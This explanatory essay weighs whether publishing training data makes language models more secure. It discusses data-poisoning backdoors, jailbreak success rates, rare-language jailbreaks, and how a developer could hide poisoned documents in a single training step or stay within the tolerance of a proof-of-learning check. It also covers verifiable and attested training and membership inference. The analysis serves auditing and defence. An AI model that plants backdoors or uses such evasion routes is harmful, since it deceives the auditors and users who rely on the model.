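Nobody can read the training data in full. OLMo's 6.35 trillion tokens are roughly 4.8 trillion words, which would take one person about 160,000 years to read at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year. A program can scan the text, but someone has to specify what to look for, and there may be few poisoned documents to find, since 250 were enough for the gibberish backdoor. An attacker can also encrypt the poisoned material so that it reads as nonsense until the trigger appears.

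Reading the weights doesn't explain the model's behaviour either. A reviewer can see from a line of code that it sends a file to an outside address, but no single weight has such a meaning. Xu and colleagues write that they "do not claim to understand the internal behavior" of their own models.

Their safety test results also don't suggest that publishing training data makes a model more robust. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against the smaller Apertus 1.5 and 21.0% against Olmo 3 7B. Among models with undisclosed data, the rate was 1.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B and 39.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The developer's safety training probably affects these rates far more than publishing the data does.

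Zingg and colleagues note that incentives also make models hard to repair. A software update protects the person who installs it, but someone who uses a jailbroken model to harm others has no reason to replace it. This problem matters less for agent hijacking, where the hospital is the victim and wants the repair. The Swiss team asks for an email address before each download, partly so that it can tell users about updates.

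Published training data can also help attackers. Jailbreaks succeed more often in languages that are rare in the training data, perhaps because the model can process the request but doesn't detect that it is harmful. An attacker can use the published data to find those languages. A hospital should therefore test its model in every language its patients use. An attacker who knows the developer's filters can write poisoned text that passes them.

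Open-source software may also be less secure than the comparison suggests. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities, and serious flaws have stayed in public code for years.

### Proving that the weights came from the data

The third premise, rebuilding, fails because of cost and rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and it rounds to 1,000 again after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and they add thousands of numbers at once in an order that depends on the hardware. Two training runs with the same data and code therefore usually end with different weights.

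Without a way around this, a developer could publish clean data and release weights that it trained on something else. One proposed check is proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier retrains selected stretches and accepts the record if

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε,

where W is the developer's checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result and ε is a tolerance for rounding differences. A dishonest developer can try to keep its changes within the tolerance. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on. They judge another idea, a cryptographic proof that the training took place as described (a zero-knowledge proof), too expensive for developers.

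The form of verifiable training that has worked best so far removes the tolerance by controlling the order and rounding of every calculation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reproduced the training of GPT-2, with 117 million weights, exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) did this at a larger scale for the company Gensyn, with a model of 1.61 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens. The team published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last bit.

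How much an auditor learns depends on how many training steps they replay. At 4.7 million tokens per step, the run had about 85,000 steps. If the developer had secretly added one poisoned document to each of 250 steps, an auditor who replayed a random 1% of steps would have a 92% chance of replaying at least one poisoned step (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). But 250 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used contain only 420,000 tokens, so the developer could fit them all into a single step, and the chance would fall to 1%. Souly's team found that concentrating poisoned documents in few batches weakens their effect, but a developer could add more of them.

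Only a replay of every step would rule this out. The replay takes at least as much computation as the training, and Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to share the work. The larger Apertus model has about 43 times as many weights as OPEN-1B and was trained on about 42 times as many tokens, so replaying its training would take roughly 1,800 times as much computation. The reproducible calculations were about five times slower than ordinary ones. Partly for this reason, OPEN-1B was trained on a tenth as much data as a comparable OLMo model, and it does worse on benchmarks.

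*Verde* (2025), also from Gensyn, describes how a referee can settle a dispute between two auditors without repeating the whole run. The referee compares their hashes, halving the range each time, to find the first step where they disagree, and then recomputes only the disputed operation. For a run of 85,000 steps, the search would take about 17 comparisons. The procedure works as long as at least one auditor is honest.

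Auditors of OPEN-1B also rely on Gensyn's proprietary library of calculations. An exact match shows only that the weights came from the declared data. If that data contains a backdoor, every step will still match. Even the order of clean data can influence a model, and a developer could try many orders until one produces the model it wants. Zingg and colleagues suggest that the developer first publish a hash of the data and then use a public random number to select the documents and their order.

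Attested training uses trusted hardware instead of a replay. The developer runs the training code in an isolated part of the chip called a trusted execution environment. The hardware computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The code adds hashes of the training data and the finished weights to a signed report. A ministry can then check the published code, data and weights against the report. The ministry has to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer, and to assume that nobody has broken the environment's protections.

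| Method | What it would prove | Size so far | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checked stretches roughly match the declared training | Too fragile to rely on | The developer, within the tolerance |
| Verifiable training | Replayed steps match exactly | 1.61 billion weights | Whoever replays the steps, and the maker of the software they use |
| Attested training | The declared code turned the declared data into these weights | Small models and fine-tuning | The chip manufacturer |

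For now, a hospital that uses Apertus or OLMo has to trust the developer's word that the published data produced the weights.

### What supporters of openness reply

Supporters of openness can accept most of this and still argue that published data is valuable. Ai2 says in *Open by design* (2026) that researchers without the data and methods are "left studying a black box". One of its examples is a Georgia Tech team that traced OLMo's ability to reason about social situations back to the training data. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, writing with a lot of dialogue had an outsized influence. Nobody outside the developer could do this with a model whose data is secret. Much other independent research, such as the safety studies of DeepSeek-R1 that Casper and colleagues mention, needs only the weights.

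Outside research can also help developers improve the next version of a model. A method for detecting invented statements from a model's activations worked on Llama but at first failed on Apertus. Researchers found that Apertus's activations grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After they corrected for this, the detector gave an invented statement a higher score than a sound one about 90% of the time. The finding led Apertus's Swiss developers to revisit part of their training method.

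Publishing training data also supports accountability, because a scanner invented in 2028 can still search the data of a 2026 model. A developer who hides a backdoor in the data therefore risks discovery for years. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this risk deters anyone while detection is so poor. Their doubt is reasonable for a careful attacker, but it applies much less to honest mistakes, such as the leftover caption prompts, which nobody had tried to hide.

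A closed developer could offer some of the same benefits by letting a government auditor inspect its data under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else would then have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would have no simple way to confirm that the weights were trained on that data.

Openness also protects against losing access. In 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Nobody can withdraw weights that a ministry has already downloaded, even if the training data was never published. Models released without their data may also perform better, because restricting a model to publishable data can reduce performance. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a score of 30.7 for its 7-billion-weight model on a set of coding tests, compared with 46.1 for the slightly larger Qwen3 8B.

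### What outsiders can infer about undisclosed data

When the training data is secret, an auditor can try membership inference, which means guessing from the model's behaviour whether the data included a particular text. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, which is how poorly the model predicts it. Training on a text lowers this loss, so an unusually low value suggests that the developer used the text.

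The signal is very weak in large pretrained models, which may train on a document only once among trillions of tokens. Suppose the loss on medical articles varies with a standard deviation of 0.30, and training on an article once lowers its loss by 0.01. Given one article from the training data and one from outside it, an auditor who picks the one with the lower loss will be right only 51% of the time, because ordinary differences in difficulty between articles are much larger than the effect of training. Many texts outside the training data also quote or repeat texts in it, which makes the two even harder to tell apart. The studies that Zingg and colleagues review found that having the weights helps only marginally.

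Averaging over many texts helps in principle. With 10,000 articles of each kind, the same difference of 0.01 would be about 2.4 standard errors. But the two sets must be alike in every other way. If the unseen articles were published after the model's release, a difference in loss may reflect only their newer subjects.

Membership inference works better on fine-tuned models because fine-tuning may repeat a small dataset several times. In the example above, if fine-tuning lowered the loss on a patient's note by 0.6, the guess would be right 92% of the time. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes should therefore protect the resulting weights as carefully as the notes.

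In extraction, the auditor tries to make the model repeat its training text. The auditor generates many outputs, often from short openings, and looks for passages that the model continues with suspiciously high confidence or that match known documents. Researchers have extracted training text even from closed models that they could only query, and Microsoft's backdoor scanner also relies on models repeating their training text. Extracting a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that it was in the training data. Failing to extract a text shows very little, because models memorise only part of their training data.

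Some developers also try to prevent memorisation. When training Apertus, the Swiss team excluded a random subset of tokens from the loss to make it harder for the model to learn long passages word for word. This protects authors and patients, but it may also make extracting training data from the model less useful to an auditor. That hardly matters for Apertus, since the auditor can search the data directly.

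### The EU's training-data summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Providers have to name the main public datasets, say whether they used licensed data, user data or generated text, and list the websites they used most (for larger companies, the top 10% of domains by amount of content). They give the total amount of data only in broad ranges. They should also name the models that generated their synthetic text, if those models are on the market.

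Under the dates in the Act, the duty applies to models placed on the EU market since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. Older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. That later deadline covers DeepSeek-R1 but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released on August 5, 2025.

Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, but their providers must still publish the summary. Zingg and colleagues worry that lighter duties could mean less scrutiny of open models.

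The Swiss team published documentation based on the EU template with the first Apertus, and the download page for version 1.5 links to its AI Act documents. A training-data summary adds little for a security auditor of Apertus, because the full list of datasets is already public. A summary could be more useful for a model like Mistral Medium, whose denials about the camps in Xinjiang had several possible explanations. If the summary listed a Chinese model as a source of generated text, training on that text would become a more plausible explanation.

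A summary would not help an auditor find 250 poisoned documents, because it lists websites and datasets rather than individual pages, and a poisoner can choose sites too small to appear. Outsiders also cannot check that the summary is complete. A ministry negotiating with a developer could ask for more, such as hashes of the data files behind the summary. The hashes would reveal nothing about the content, but if something went wrong, an investigator could check that the files the developer handed over matched them.
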